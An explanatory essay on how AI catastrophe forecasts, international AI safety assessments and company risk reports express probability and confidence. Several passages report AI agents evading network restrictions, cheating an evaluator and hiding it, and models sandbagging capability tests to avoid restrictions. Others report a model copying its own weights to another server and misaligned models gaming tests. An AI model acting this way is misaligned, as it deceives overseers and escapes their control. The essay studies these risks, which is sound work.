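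This table is not evidence of a rising trend, because the people and the questions changed along with the dates. A panel that repeatedly asks the same people the same question is better for measuring a trend. The Forecasting Research Institute now runs one, which *Introducing LEAP* describes as a three-year survey of leading AI experts, superforecasters and the public. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that between mid-2025 and spring 2026 both experts and superforecasters raised their expectations of AI's impact by 2040. They rated impact on a scale of how much a technology changes society, with credit cards at level 7 and the rise of humans at level 10. A high score does not mean a catastrophe, so the shift cannot simply be added to an estimate of the probability of extinction.

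Even this careful project had to correct its first report. The error concerned a question that asked panelists to predict how the panel would later judge AI's progress, which is not quite the same as estimating the probability of that progress.

### Multiplying the steps

Models that break a catastrophe into steps resemble the reactor engineers' event trees. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith published the best-known one in 2021, with six steps and about a 5% chance of catastrophe by 2070, which he later raised to about 10%. In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, the health economist Bates adapted the steps and asked 42 people from online communities interested in the subject about them. Fourteen considered themselves at least marginally expert. For each step, respondents were to assume that general AI exists and that the earlier steps have happened.

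| Step | Average, everyone | Average, experts |
|---|---|---|
| People have strong incentives to build and use general AI | 97.2% | 95.1% |
| Safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe but attractive ones | 72.8% | 75.6% |
| Nobody deliberately gives the AI a catastrophic task | 62.5% | 69.3% |
| The AI gets the opportunity to do a lot of damage | 85.1% | 85.9% |
| It goes on to disempower nearly all of humanity | 57.0% | 75.9% |
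| This is an existential catastrophe | 87.2% | 91.1% |
| **All six (product)** | **18.7%** | **29.6%** |

The third step is there because Bates was estimating the risk from AI that escapes control, and not from people who misuse it.

Bates argued that 18.7% is misleading because it does not reflect how much the answers varied. To include the variation, Bates picked one person's answer at random for each step, multiplied the six answers, and repeated this 5,000 times. About half of the results were below 3%, and about 5% were 50% or higher. A single low answer makes the product small, and a high answer at another step cannot make up for it, since even multiplying by 100% does not raise the product. Bates concluded that the risk is probably below 3%, and gave 1.6% as the best estimate.

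A smaller example shows where such a figure comes from. Suppose a catastrophe requires two steps, and an optimist gives each step a 10% chance while a pessimist gives each 90%. Picking one of their estimates at random for each step produces four equally likely combinations.

| First step | Second step | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 1% |
| 10% | 90% | 9% |
| 90% | 10% | 9% |
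| 90% | 90% | 81% |

The ordinary average of the last column is 25%, but three of the four results are 9% or less. The median and the *geometric mean* (the fourth root of the product of the four results) are both 9%. Bates also used a geometric mean to calculate the 1.6%.

If the rows are four ways the world might be, a catastrophe happens in 25% of cases, which is the right figure for a single choice made now. The colleague at the chemical plant averaged the 1% and 9% models for the same reason. The geometric mean cannot serve as a probability here, because it gives 9% for catastrophe and 63% for no catastrophe, and these add up to 72% instead of 100%.

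The geometric mean makes more sense if the experts are all estimating one quantity from the same evidence and each is wrong by some factor. If the true risk is 9%, someone who says 81% is nine times too high, someone who says 1% is nine times too low, and the errors cancel. Using the geometric mean therefore assumes that the optimist and the pessimist are misjudging the same risk, when they may be describing two different futures. Rasmussen's reactor team also used the geometric mean when they combined two rival models of the control rods.

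Picking the answers separately also assumes that a person's view of one step is unrelated to their view of the next. Someone who doubts that AI is hard to make safe may also doubt that it could overpower humanity. If the optimist's two answers stay together, and the pessimist's do too, only the first and last rows of the small example remain, and the average rises from 25% to 41%. In Bates's data, the ordinary average likewise rises, from about 9.6% when the answers are mixed to about 17.3% when each person's answers are kept together. Bates acknowledges that linked steps are a serious weakness of the method. Another weakness is that it tests only one model, in which only one general AI is ever invented.

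The 1.6% is thus a poor replacement for the 18.7%, but Bates is right that the spread matters. The average is enough for a funder deciding today, but one who can pay for research first also needs to know that most of the risk may lie in a few very dangerous scenarios, and which step would best reveal whether we are in one of them. Bates chooses the fifth step, where the experts and the others also differed most. Bates also did not consider 1.6% negligible, and compared it to the risk of dying while donating bone marrow to a stranger.

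### Three routes to a probability

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should not base policy on any of these figures. A government that restricts people owes them a reason, and the forecaster who supplied the probability has to provide it. Forecasters can appeal to past cases, a theory or personal judgment, but Narayanan and Kapoor think that none of these can justify a probability of extinction by AI.

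Insurers can estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, and the estimate might vary by 20% depending on which drivers they choose. For AI catastrophe, people have suggested comparisons with animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor object that we can't learn from any of these whether anyone will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

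Defenders of forecasting reply that people usefully forecast many important events that lack a good set of precedents. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the estimated chance that Russia would invade Ukraine rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 70% on February 11, 2022, while commentators were still publishing contradictory articles. Russia invaded on February 24. The example shows that a probability can be useful without a long record behind it, and that changes in it are informative. But states have invaded their neighbours many times, while there has been no case of extinction by AI to learn from. The lack of precedents is a good reason to distrust a precise figure, but it doesn't rule out having a probability at all. Narayanan and Kapoor largely accept this, and don't object in principle to probabilities for unique events.

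Astronomers can use theory to estimate the chance of an asteroid impact larger than any they have seen, because they have observed thousands of small impacts and know how the frequency falls as the size rises. Data from nuclear tests help them work out how large an impact would have to be to ruin the world's harvests. The unknowns in AI concern technology and government, and nobody has equations for those. Some researchers have tried to predict general AI by assuming that it would need about as much computation as a human brain. Narayanan and Kapoor consider this approach much less reliable than the physics of asteroids, and it doesn't address the chance of losing control of AI.

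This criticism also applies to the step-by-step models, because their inputs are opinions. Still, they can show where people disagree. Bates's experts and non-experts gave similar answers to five of the six steps, and the remaining step accounted for nearly all of the difference between the two groups' totals, 18.7% and 29.6%. This is useful even to someone who believes neither total, and the totals alone would not have shown it.

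This leaves estimates based on judgment, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". The tournament's participants explained their answers at length, but Narayanan and Kapoor found that the explanations contained the same speculation about superintelligent AI that anyone might offer. Forecasters can try to allow for the chance that their reasoning is wrong, but they cannot calculate that chance from any model. Ord and colleagues' formula for flawed arguments had the same problem.

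Narayanan and Kapoor show that a good track record, which might otherwise substitute for an explanation, is very weak evidence of how well someone forecasts rare events. For example, one forecaster might be perfect and a second just as good except for never going below 1%, so that a one-in-a-million risk becomes 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, their forecasts differ on only one event in a hundred, and then only slightly. It would take about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule, and a trillion under another, to be fairly sure of seeing the perfect forecaster score higher.

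This is their most original point, and it applies especially to low estimates. The tournament's 0.38% might be thousands of times too high without forecasting scores revealing it. But the same formula implies that scores under the first rule would reveal a forecaster who never went below 10% after roughly ten thousand forecasts. Track records are therefore a little more informative about someone who gives a figure like Hubinger's, although skill at predicting elections may not carry over to AI.

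Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high, because people who think AI will transform the world are more likely to study it, and in some circles a high estimate signals commitment to the cause. These are good reasons not to treat a survey average as the actual risk, though a person can still weigh the arguments and hold a probability. Narayanan and Kapoor would give more weight to superforecasters than to AI experts because trained forecasters have usually done better in past research, but the tournament's first 38 results don't support that preference.

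### Words instead of numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor would rather people stopped giving probabilities of AI catastrophe. As an example of how badly people interpret them, they cite Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, who called herself a techno-optimist because she put the chance of doom at only 15%. They disagree with a 2023 statement by AI scientists and executives that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority", but they prefer its bluntness to numerical estimates.

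Their critics answer that calling a risk "negligible" or "not urgent" also says something about its probability, but in a form that nobody can check afterwards. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano warned of a "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic loss of control in the very near term. Some readers might take that to mean 2% and others 40%, much as Kent's colleagues had disagreed about what "serious possibility" meant.

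People who give probabilities can also say how much a given event would change their minds. Suppose one person puts the risk of AI catastrophe at one in a million and another at 10%, and an AI-assisted attack then shuts down a country's power grid for a day. The first might go up to one in a thousand and the second only to 10.2%, because the second had expected such attacks all along. Others can infer from the sizes of these changes what each person had expected in the coming years. Forecasts of such nearer events can also be checked against what happens, so people who are repeatedly surprised by AI's progress lose credibility. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves favour forecasts of AI's abilities and economic effects, for much the same reason.

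Khan's remark is an objection to giving a number without context, and most of the faults in the headlines about Hubinger are of this kind. Stating the outcome, the date and what the forecaster assumes about regulation would fix many of them. A range would also help, but only if it shows how much people's estimates differ. According to a comment on the 2026 survey, the middle 90% of the tournament's estimates for extinction by AI ran from about one in a million to 37%, even without the seven people who answered zero.

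### Uncertainty cuts both ways

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should reject restrictions on AI development and choose policies that help "even if the risk is negligible". They add that restrictions are likely to *increase* the risk. A reader objected in a comment that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary or harmful either. The reader accepted that policies should do some good if the risk is tiny, but asked why they should not also do good if it is high.

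Another commenter pointed out that restrictions may themselves have enormous downsides. Narayanan and Kapoor answer by putting the burden of proof on those who want to limit people's freedom, and for that reason they decline to examine whether forecasts might be too low. This political principle is reasonable, but it is not evidence that the risk is small.

A Bayesian would say that the government has to act on some probability whatever it does, since leaving AI alone is also a choice. The figures don't have to be exact to be useful. Suppose a measure would halve the risk of extinction by AI in a world of 8 billion people.

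| Assumed risk | Source | Expected deaths averted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | near the bottom of the tournament's range | 4,000 |
| 0.38% | superforecasters' median | 15 million |
| 3% | AI experts' median | 120 million |

A cheap programme of safety research that had this effect would be worth paying for in every row, so officials would not need to settle who is right. But a long halt to AI development might delay medicines that would save many lives, and whether it was worthwhile could depend on which row is right. An official who picked 3% for that decision because it was the experts' median would be basing the choice on a disputed figure.

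Narayanan and Kapoor's case is strongest here. They warn that when billions of lives are at stake, even a 1% risk seems to justify almost any measure, so the decision depends on a number nobody can check. They also cite Friedman and Zeckhauser's work on confidence and judge that the AI estimates do badly on two of its three tests, because the evidence is weak and reasonable opinions differ widely. Friedman and Zeckhauser would require reliable evidence before a government does harm, and a costly restriction on AI may call for such evidence even if an official privately thinks the risk is about 3%.

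Narayanan and Kapoor want forecasters to explain how they reached each forecast and what evidence they used, but do not ask them to stop forecasting. They praise the tournament for publishing its participants' reasoning, and think officials should ignore surveys that report only an average.

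## How AI assessments and company risk reports state confidence

Narayanan and Kapoor want officials to see the evidence and reasoning behind a forecast, which official assessments of AI are supposed to provide. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reviews what general-purpose AI systems can do, what dangers they pose and how to manage those dangers. World leaders asked for the series at a summit in England in 2023. More than 100 experts contributed to this second edition, including advisers nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations.

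The contributors disagree about a lot. Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the report, has put the chance that AI "turns out catastrophic" at 20%. Kapoor, a member of the writing group, thinks nobody can justify such figures, and Narayanan is a senior adviser. According to the disclaimer, the report does not necessarily represent the views of any of them.

### Everyday words and four scenarios

The introduction contains no scale of likelihood or confidence. Bengio and colleagues use everyday words such as "likely", "plausible" and "uncertain", writing, for example, that AI will "likely" automate a wide range of cognitive tasks. In a climate report, "likely" would mean a chance of at least 66%, and in an American intelligence report, 55% to 80%. Here readers have to supply their own meaning, as Kent's colleagues did with "serious possibility".

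The introduction warns that the evidence is uneven. There is robust evidence for some risks, such as harm from AI-generated media, while the evidence for others comes from modelling, laboratory studies and theory. But someone reading a single sentence in the summary often can't tell which kind of evidence supports it.

On disputed questions, Bengio and colleagues set out the positions and the reasons for them. They define loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, when regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. Some experts find this implausible, and others think it likely enough to deserve attention because the harm could be so severe. The two sides disagree about what AI will be able to do, how it will tend to behave and how people will deploy it. Explaining the disagreement is more useful than rating it "low agreement", because readers can see what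 kind of evidence might settle it. But they cannot tell from "some" and "others" whether the experts are split evenly or nine to one.

For the years to 2030, the report presents four scenarios developed by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD).

| Scenario | AI in 2030 | Historical comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Quick at tasks that take people hours, but unreliable | Speed of passenger aircraft after 1960 |
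| Progress slows | A useful assistant | Discovery of antibiotics after the 1960s |
| Progress continues | An expert collaborator that can do month-long professional tasks | Computing power on chips |
| Progress accelerates | Matches or surpasses people at cognitive tasks | DNA sequencing from 2000 to 2020 |

Bengio and colleagues call all four scenarios plausible but give none of them a probability. A ministry can still test a plan against each one, much as British planners can use the individual model runs in UKCP18. But if a plan works in three scenarios and fails badly in the fourth, whether to keep it depends on how probable the fourth is, and "plausible" could mean 2% or 60%. Describing the four scenarios at equal length may also give readers the impression that each has about a one-in-four chance.

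### The UN panel's broad consensus

In July 2026 the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) published a preliminary report. The UN General Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members, and Bengio co-chairs it. Its mandate is to document scientific consensus and disagreement. In the executive summary, the members write that the gap between AI's abilities and methods for managing its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes", without saying how likely that is.

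A disclaimer describes the report as "a broad consensus among its members" and adds that no member has to endorse every point. This covers the whole document, so a reader can't tell which statements the members disputed. If the report had 100 findings and each of the 40 members rejected five, the rejections could be spread evenly, with two members against each finding, or all fall on the same ten findings, with half the members against each. The report could be called a broad consensus in either case. The phrase also describes only the members' agreement, whereas the climate panel's agreement rating is meant to cover scientists in general.

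The members are more specific in a section on evidence gaps, which lists seven areas where they "cannot yet draw confident scientific conclusions". Four of these areas show how much the gaps differ.

| Area | The gap |
|---|---|
| Productivity of the whole economy | Forecasts diverge because they rest on different assumptions about adoption and new kinds of work |
| Energy, water and other resources | Nobody measures or reports the effects in a standard way over AI's whole life cycle |
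| Chemical and biological attacks by non-state groups | Studies show that AI is lowering the expertise needed, but the extent of the risk is poorly understood |
| Rules and other governance measures | More than 40 types exist, with little evidence about how well they work |

The first gap is model uncertainty and the second is missing data. More measurement would close the second but might do little for the first, so a single grade of "low confidence" would have hidden a useful distinction. The executive summary warns in general terms that evidence lags behind AI, but the list comes near the end of the report. A minister who reads only the summary will miss it, just as readers of EPA summaries missed the uncertainty in the appendixes.

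The UN panel's central warning, on its web page for the *Preliminary Report*, is that current safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. The panel states this without qualification, although it has little evidence about how well governance measures work in practice. That lack of evidence is compatible with the warning, because safeguards include technical protections as well as rules. If the panel had graded its confidence in the warning, readers would know how firmly its members hold it.

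### Declining to predict a loss of control

The UN panel's first brief on a single topic, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, came out in September 2026. AI agents are systems that can plan and act on their own. Between May and July, agents in cybersecurity training and tests at OpenAI got around network restrictions, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. They also compromised parts of the systems of OpenAI and Hugging Face, another AI company, and no human directed the individual steps.

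The panel gave no probability or date for a severe loss of control. According to its press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), it also declined to treat "that uncertainty as evidence that these systems will stay controllable". This reasoning is sound, because the lack of an estimate does not imply that the probability is low. Narayanan and Kapoor started from a similar lack of reliable estimates and advised governments to reject restrictions on AI.

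Other parts of the press release are less careful, such as the unhedged claim that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling". The panel also offers two explanations for what happened. The "default interpretation" is that people overlooked basic cybersecurity. The graver one is that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, a problem known as *misalignment*. These explanations resemble the two models of the chemical plant. If carelessness explains nearly everything, tighter network security would prevent most repeats, but if training is also to blame, more capable agents may find ways around it. The panel does not say in the press release how much weight each explanation deserves.

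In the Tech Policy Press article *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) emphasize the first almost exclusively. They argue that the agents did exactly what OpenAI had built them to do, and that talk of misalignment shifts the blame from the company to the model. They also object to the brief's statement, about outcomes as extreme as human extinction, that "No reliable estimate of these outcomes' likelihood is available." They argue that this sounds neutral but serves to justify concern. They think companies' legal liability is reason enough to act, without relying on contested claims about catastrophe.

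For many decisions they are right. OpenAI should secure its test networks whether the chance of extinction is one in a million or 10%. But they also quote a passage from the brief which points out that some losses may be too large for a single firm to cover. The threat of a lawsuit does little to deter a company from risking damage it could never pay for. Governments that want to prevent such damage need some idea of how likely it is.

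Tucker and colleagues are also right that the brief mixes observation with interpretation. The panel explains that words like "goal" and "cheat" are shorthand for observable behaviour, but then writes that agents "willingly took the risk" of getting no reward. Investigators can read what the agents wrote and did, but they can be much less sure why the agents did it. The critics make the same mistake in the other direction when they write, "This is not a case of misalignment". Separate confidence grades for what happened and for its cause would have improved both documents.

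### Three findings with grades

The table below rewrites three findings from Bengio and colleagues in the climate panel's format. The grades are illustrative, and another author could reasonably choose different ones.

| Finding, in brief | With grades |
|---|---|
| AI has not affected overall employment so far, but there are signs of falling demand for junior workers in some occupations | By 2025, AI had not measurably changed overall employment in the United States or Denmark (medium confidence). It had reduced the employment of young workers in some occupations (low confidence). |
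| Current AI systems lack the capabilities to cause a loss of control | The systems available in late 2025 could not cause a loss of control (medium confidence) |
| AI progress could plausibly accelerate dramatically by 2030 | Limited evidence, low agreement |

An author who has to write "low confidence" about AI's effect on employment must decide whether the grade applies to the claim that young workers lost ground or to the claim that AI was the cause. Studies in the United States and Denmark found no link between AI and overall employment. Other studies found that since late 2022 employment has fallen among young Americans in the occupations most exposed to AI, while older workers in the same occupations have held steady or gained. British firms with high exposure have also slowed their hiring, especially of juniors. The loss among young workers is fairly clear, but AI's role is less clear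 because interest rates also rose sharply in 2022. The rating of the evidence is arbitrary, because the climate panel's guidance does not specify whether two national studies count as "limited" or "medium".

The second finding would gain the most from a required confidence grade. Bengio and colleagues state it as a plain fact, which climate authors may do only when the evidence is overwhelming. They support it by reporting that agents lost track of long tasks and could not reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent computing power for copies of themselves. But they also report that models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them. In some experiments, models scored lower on tests of their abilities when told that high scores would lead to restrictions. Dangerous abilities could therefore go undetected, which weakens any finding that rests on tests. To grade the finding, Bengio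 and colleagues would have had to weigh these points against each other in the same sentence.

The incident at OpenAI does not refute the finding, because people stopped the agents and AI had advanced since the report's evidence cutoff in December 2025. Still, a minister who had read "medium confidence" in February would have had less reason to be surprised in the summer. The grade would also depend on how "loss of control" is defined. The UN brief's definition covers any case where people can no longer reliably steer, limit or halt an AI system that acts on its own. That is easier to meet than the February definition, which requires that regaining control be extremely costly or impossible.

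The strict format is less informative for the third finding than the forecasts that Bengio and colleagues quote. In a pilot study, forecasters estimated the chance that AI would soon make as much progress in two years as it had made in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median was 20% among AI experts and 8% among superforecasters. "Unlikely" on the climate panel's scale would cover both figures, but under the panel's rules, a finding with limited evidence and low agreement gets only those two ratings.

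The same study also has a conditional forecast. If AI outperformed human researchers on month-long projects, the estimate rose to 18%, apparently among the superforecasters. This is close to what Friedman and Zeckhauser mean by responsiveness. Readers can see from it which development to watch for and roughly how much it should change their minds. They need this because the forecasts predate AI's advances in 2026 and the forecasters might well answer differently now.

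### Would a common scale be worth the trouble?

The best argument for a scale is that the reports already use words such as "likely", and defining them would take little work. Grades would also let readers compare editions. If a finding rose from low to medium confidence from one year to the next, a government would know the evidence had improved even if the wording had not changed. In the experiment on eye protection, people who saw no label for the quality of the evidence trusted the figures more than people who were told the quality was low. Readers of an ungraded AI report may likewise trust weakly supported findings more than they would if the report graded them.

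The first obstacle to grading confidence in AI assessments is limited time. Climate authors have several years to debate grades, but the AI safety report comes out every year, and the UN panel plans to issue updates between reports. Findings about AI also go out of date quickly. In February, Bengio and colleagues wrote that if current trends continued, AI could complete software tasks lasting several days by 2030. In July, the UN panel wrote that agents would "soon" complete tasks that take programmers days or weeks, if improvement continued at its recent rate. A "high confidence" grade on what current systems cannot do might be out of date before the next edition, so each grade would need a date and the names of the models it covers.

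Companies also hold much of the evidence and have commercial reasons to keep it private. The climate panel's grid has no category for evidence that exists but that the authors can't see. The authors would have to rate the evidence "limited", and readers might conclude that nobody had studied the question.

Many findings also come from a single study. In a single competition, one AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. In at least one laboratory study, a model copied what it had been led to believe were its own code and weights to a new server. When there is only one study, authors cannot rate the agreement between studies. By the time another team repeats the work, the company may have replaced the model, so a different result could mean either that the first study was wrong or that the new model behaves differently.

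Copying the climate panel's whole system would probably be a mistake, since even the panel's own authors often misapply it. A smaller version seems worth trying. AI assessments could define their likelihood words and rate evidence and agreement separately for the dozen or so findings that matter most to governments. They should keep their explanations of why experts disagree, which the climate panel's summaries tend to lose.

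### Safety cases

AI companies have to decide whether to release their models, and they can see evidence about those models that outside assessors cannot. They can justify a release with a *safety case*, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, study a safety case for the claim that deploying an AI system "does not pose unacceptable cyber risk". The argument divides this claim into two smaller ones, each supported by further claims and evidence. The first is that the system would not help people carry out conventional cyberattacks in any realistic setting, even without safeguards. The second is that it poses no risk of new kinds of attack.

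Developers state the main claim of a safety case as fact, so an executive still has to ask how sure they are. Barrett and colleagues compare the developers to a forecaster who predicts a sunny day. If such predictions have been wrong one time in twenty, the forecaster can add, "I am 95% confident." That figure describes how reliable the forecasts are, based on a long record. AI developers have no comparable record of safety cases that turned out right or wrong.

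They can instead build up a figure from the parts of the argument. Barrett and colleagues took a fragment with seven parts, all of them necessary, and used two methods. One multiplies the probabilities that the parts hold, and the other adds up the doubts. If each part has a 99.3% chance of holding, the results are

0.993<sup>7</sup> ≈ 95%

100% − (7 × 0.7%) ≈ 95%

Multiplying the probabilities assumes that the parts fail independently, as it did in the reactor study's fault trees. Adding up the probabilities that each part is wrong and subtracting the total from 100% gives a lower limit that holds even if the parts are not independent. With 95% confidence in each part, the product would drop to about 70%. A full case might have 50 parts, and each would then need a probability of about 99.9% for the whole to reach 95%. Barrett and colleagues expect that developers would find even 99.3% very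 hard to achieve, especially for claims about the future.

Developers can have more confidence in a claim if they have several independent arguments for it, like Giddings and Mangano's fallback arguments for the safety of the Large Hadron Collider. They can also make a weaker claim, such as that the chance of damage above a certain sum is at most some percentage, and have more confidence in that than in the claim that there is no unacceptable risk. Helgeson, Bradley and Hill suggested the same trade between precision and confidence for climate findings.

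Even 95% confidence in a safety case may be too little when the possible harm is catastrophic. Suppose there is no danger if the case is sound, but a 1% chance of catastrophe if it is not. With a 5% chance that the case is unsound, the overall risk of catastrophe is 1 in 2,000.

Someone also has to supply the probabilities for the individual parts. Barrett and colleagues propose using language models in place of human experts in a version of the Delphi method, in which participants give estimates, consider one another's reasons and revise. Other people could rerun the exercise and inspect the reasoning, which is harder with human experts. But a reproducible result can still be wrong, and similar language models may share errors, as the climate models behind the UK projections did.

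Barrett and colleagues conclude that credible numbers are very difficult to obtain, but that trying to obtain them improves a safety case because developers learn which doubts matter most. The Lewis reviewers took a similar view of event trees. Makers of cars and aircraft software have standards that define how much work a given level of risk requires, but developers of advanced AI have no such standard, so each company decides for itself when it has done enough.

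### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic states the main conclusions of its risk reports in words. In a 2025 pilot report, it assessed the risk that Claude Opus 4 would act on its own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe, and called that risk "very low, but not completely negligible". Anthropic used almost the same words for a later model, Claude Opus 4.6. In its *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026), it again rated the risk "very low" for Claude Mythos Preview, a much more capable model, but higher than before.

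The label therefore stayed the same while the company's estimate of the risk rose. In the same update, Anthropic disclosed errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security. It did not think the errors posed a significant danger with this model, but wrote that they reflected "a standard of rigor that would be insufficient for more capable future models". A reader who saw only "very low" would not have known that the company had this reservation about its own work.

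In June 2026, Anthropic corrected a summary that gave the risk from misalignment as "low" instead of "very low", the label in the main text (Anthropic, 2026). Few readers could have noticed the error without comparing the two passages.

Anthropic then raised the rating to "low" in August. Its *System Card* (2026) for its next models attributes the change to "increased uncertainty" after disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic thought its arguments "likely still support" the old rating.

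Ord and colleagues' formula shows why this need not be inconsistent. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the risk is 1 in 10,000 if the company's analysis is sound and 1 in 100 if it is flawed. If the chance of a flaw rises from 1% to 10%, the total risk rises from about 2 in 10,000 to about 11 in 10,000. The company then has good reason to report a higher risk, even though its analysis has not changed.

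A reader who sees only the new rating can't tell whether the company found its models more dangerous or came to trust its analysis less. The right response might be to change the models in the first case and to run better tests in the second. A rating of "very low, with medium confidence" would have stated the risk and the confidence separately.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) divides its argument into claims and gives each its own likelihood wording. One claim is that a model is "very unlikely" to have severe, general misalignment that nobody knows about. Four weaker arguments support the same conclusion.

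| Basis | Chance of severe unknown misalignment |
|---|---|
| Experience with earlier models | unlikely |
| Experiments with training designed to cause trouble | somewhat unlikely |
| The training that these models received | somewhat unlikely |
| Tests of the models' alignment | unlikely |

Several weak arguments can add up to a strong one, provided they do not share a flaw. Suppose we estimate from earlier models that the chance of such misalignment is 20%, and a set of tests would expose it 75% of the time. If the tests find nothing, the chance falls to about 6%. An equally good, independent second set that also finds nothing would lower it to 1.5%. But if a misaligned model can recognise both sets as tests, it may pass both, and the second result would then be no reason to lower the estimate further.

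The words also leave a wide range for the final risk. Anthropic considers it "somewhat likely" that its protections would prevent a catastrophe from this kind of misalignment. If that means 60%, and "very unlikely" means up to 10%, as it does for the climate panel, then the chance that the misalignment exists and the protections fail could be as high as 10% × 40%, or 4%. Anthropic presumably has a much smaller figure in mind, and it also argues that its models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act in secret. But the words alone allow a 4% chance of catastrophe, which most people would not call "low".

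*making sense of the misalignment risk model*, an explainer on the August report, notes that the report covers models as of July 15, 2026, before Anthropic released Claude Opus 5. A reader in the autumn could easily assume that the "low" rating applied to whatever model they were using.

Outside reviewers can check whether the evidence supports a rating. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's claim in February 2026 that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research and development was "very low". Anthropic gave the reviewers unpublished material. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR concluded that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its conclusion and criticised the rigour of the argument. This criticism was about confidence in the rating and did not imply that the risk was high. The Lewis group had likewise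 faulted the reactor study's error bounds without knowing whether its estimates were too high or too low. In September, Anthropic described METR's tests of a newer model as consistent with Anthropic's own rating of "low" for this risk.

Anthropic also asked one of its models, Claude Mythos 5, to review the draft of the August report. According to The Next Web, the model had access to internal messages, documents and code, and it began its review by acknowledging a conflict of interest. People can check any omission such a review finds, but a review that finds nothing wrong is only weak evidence that the report is sound, because a misaligned model would also have reason to approve it.

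Companies sometimes act before they have an estimate of the risk. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out the possibility that the models would help novices make biological or chemical weapons. This works when the precaution is not too burdensome. But a company that released a model only after ruling out every chance of severe misalignment might never release one, so it has to decide how much doubt to accept. If it describes the risk only as "very low", readers cannot tell how much doubt it accepted.
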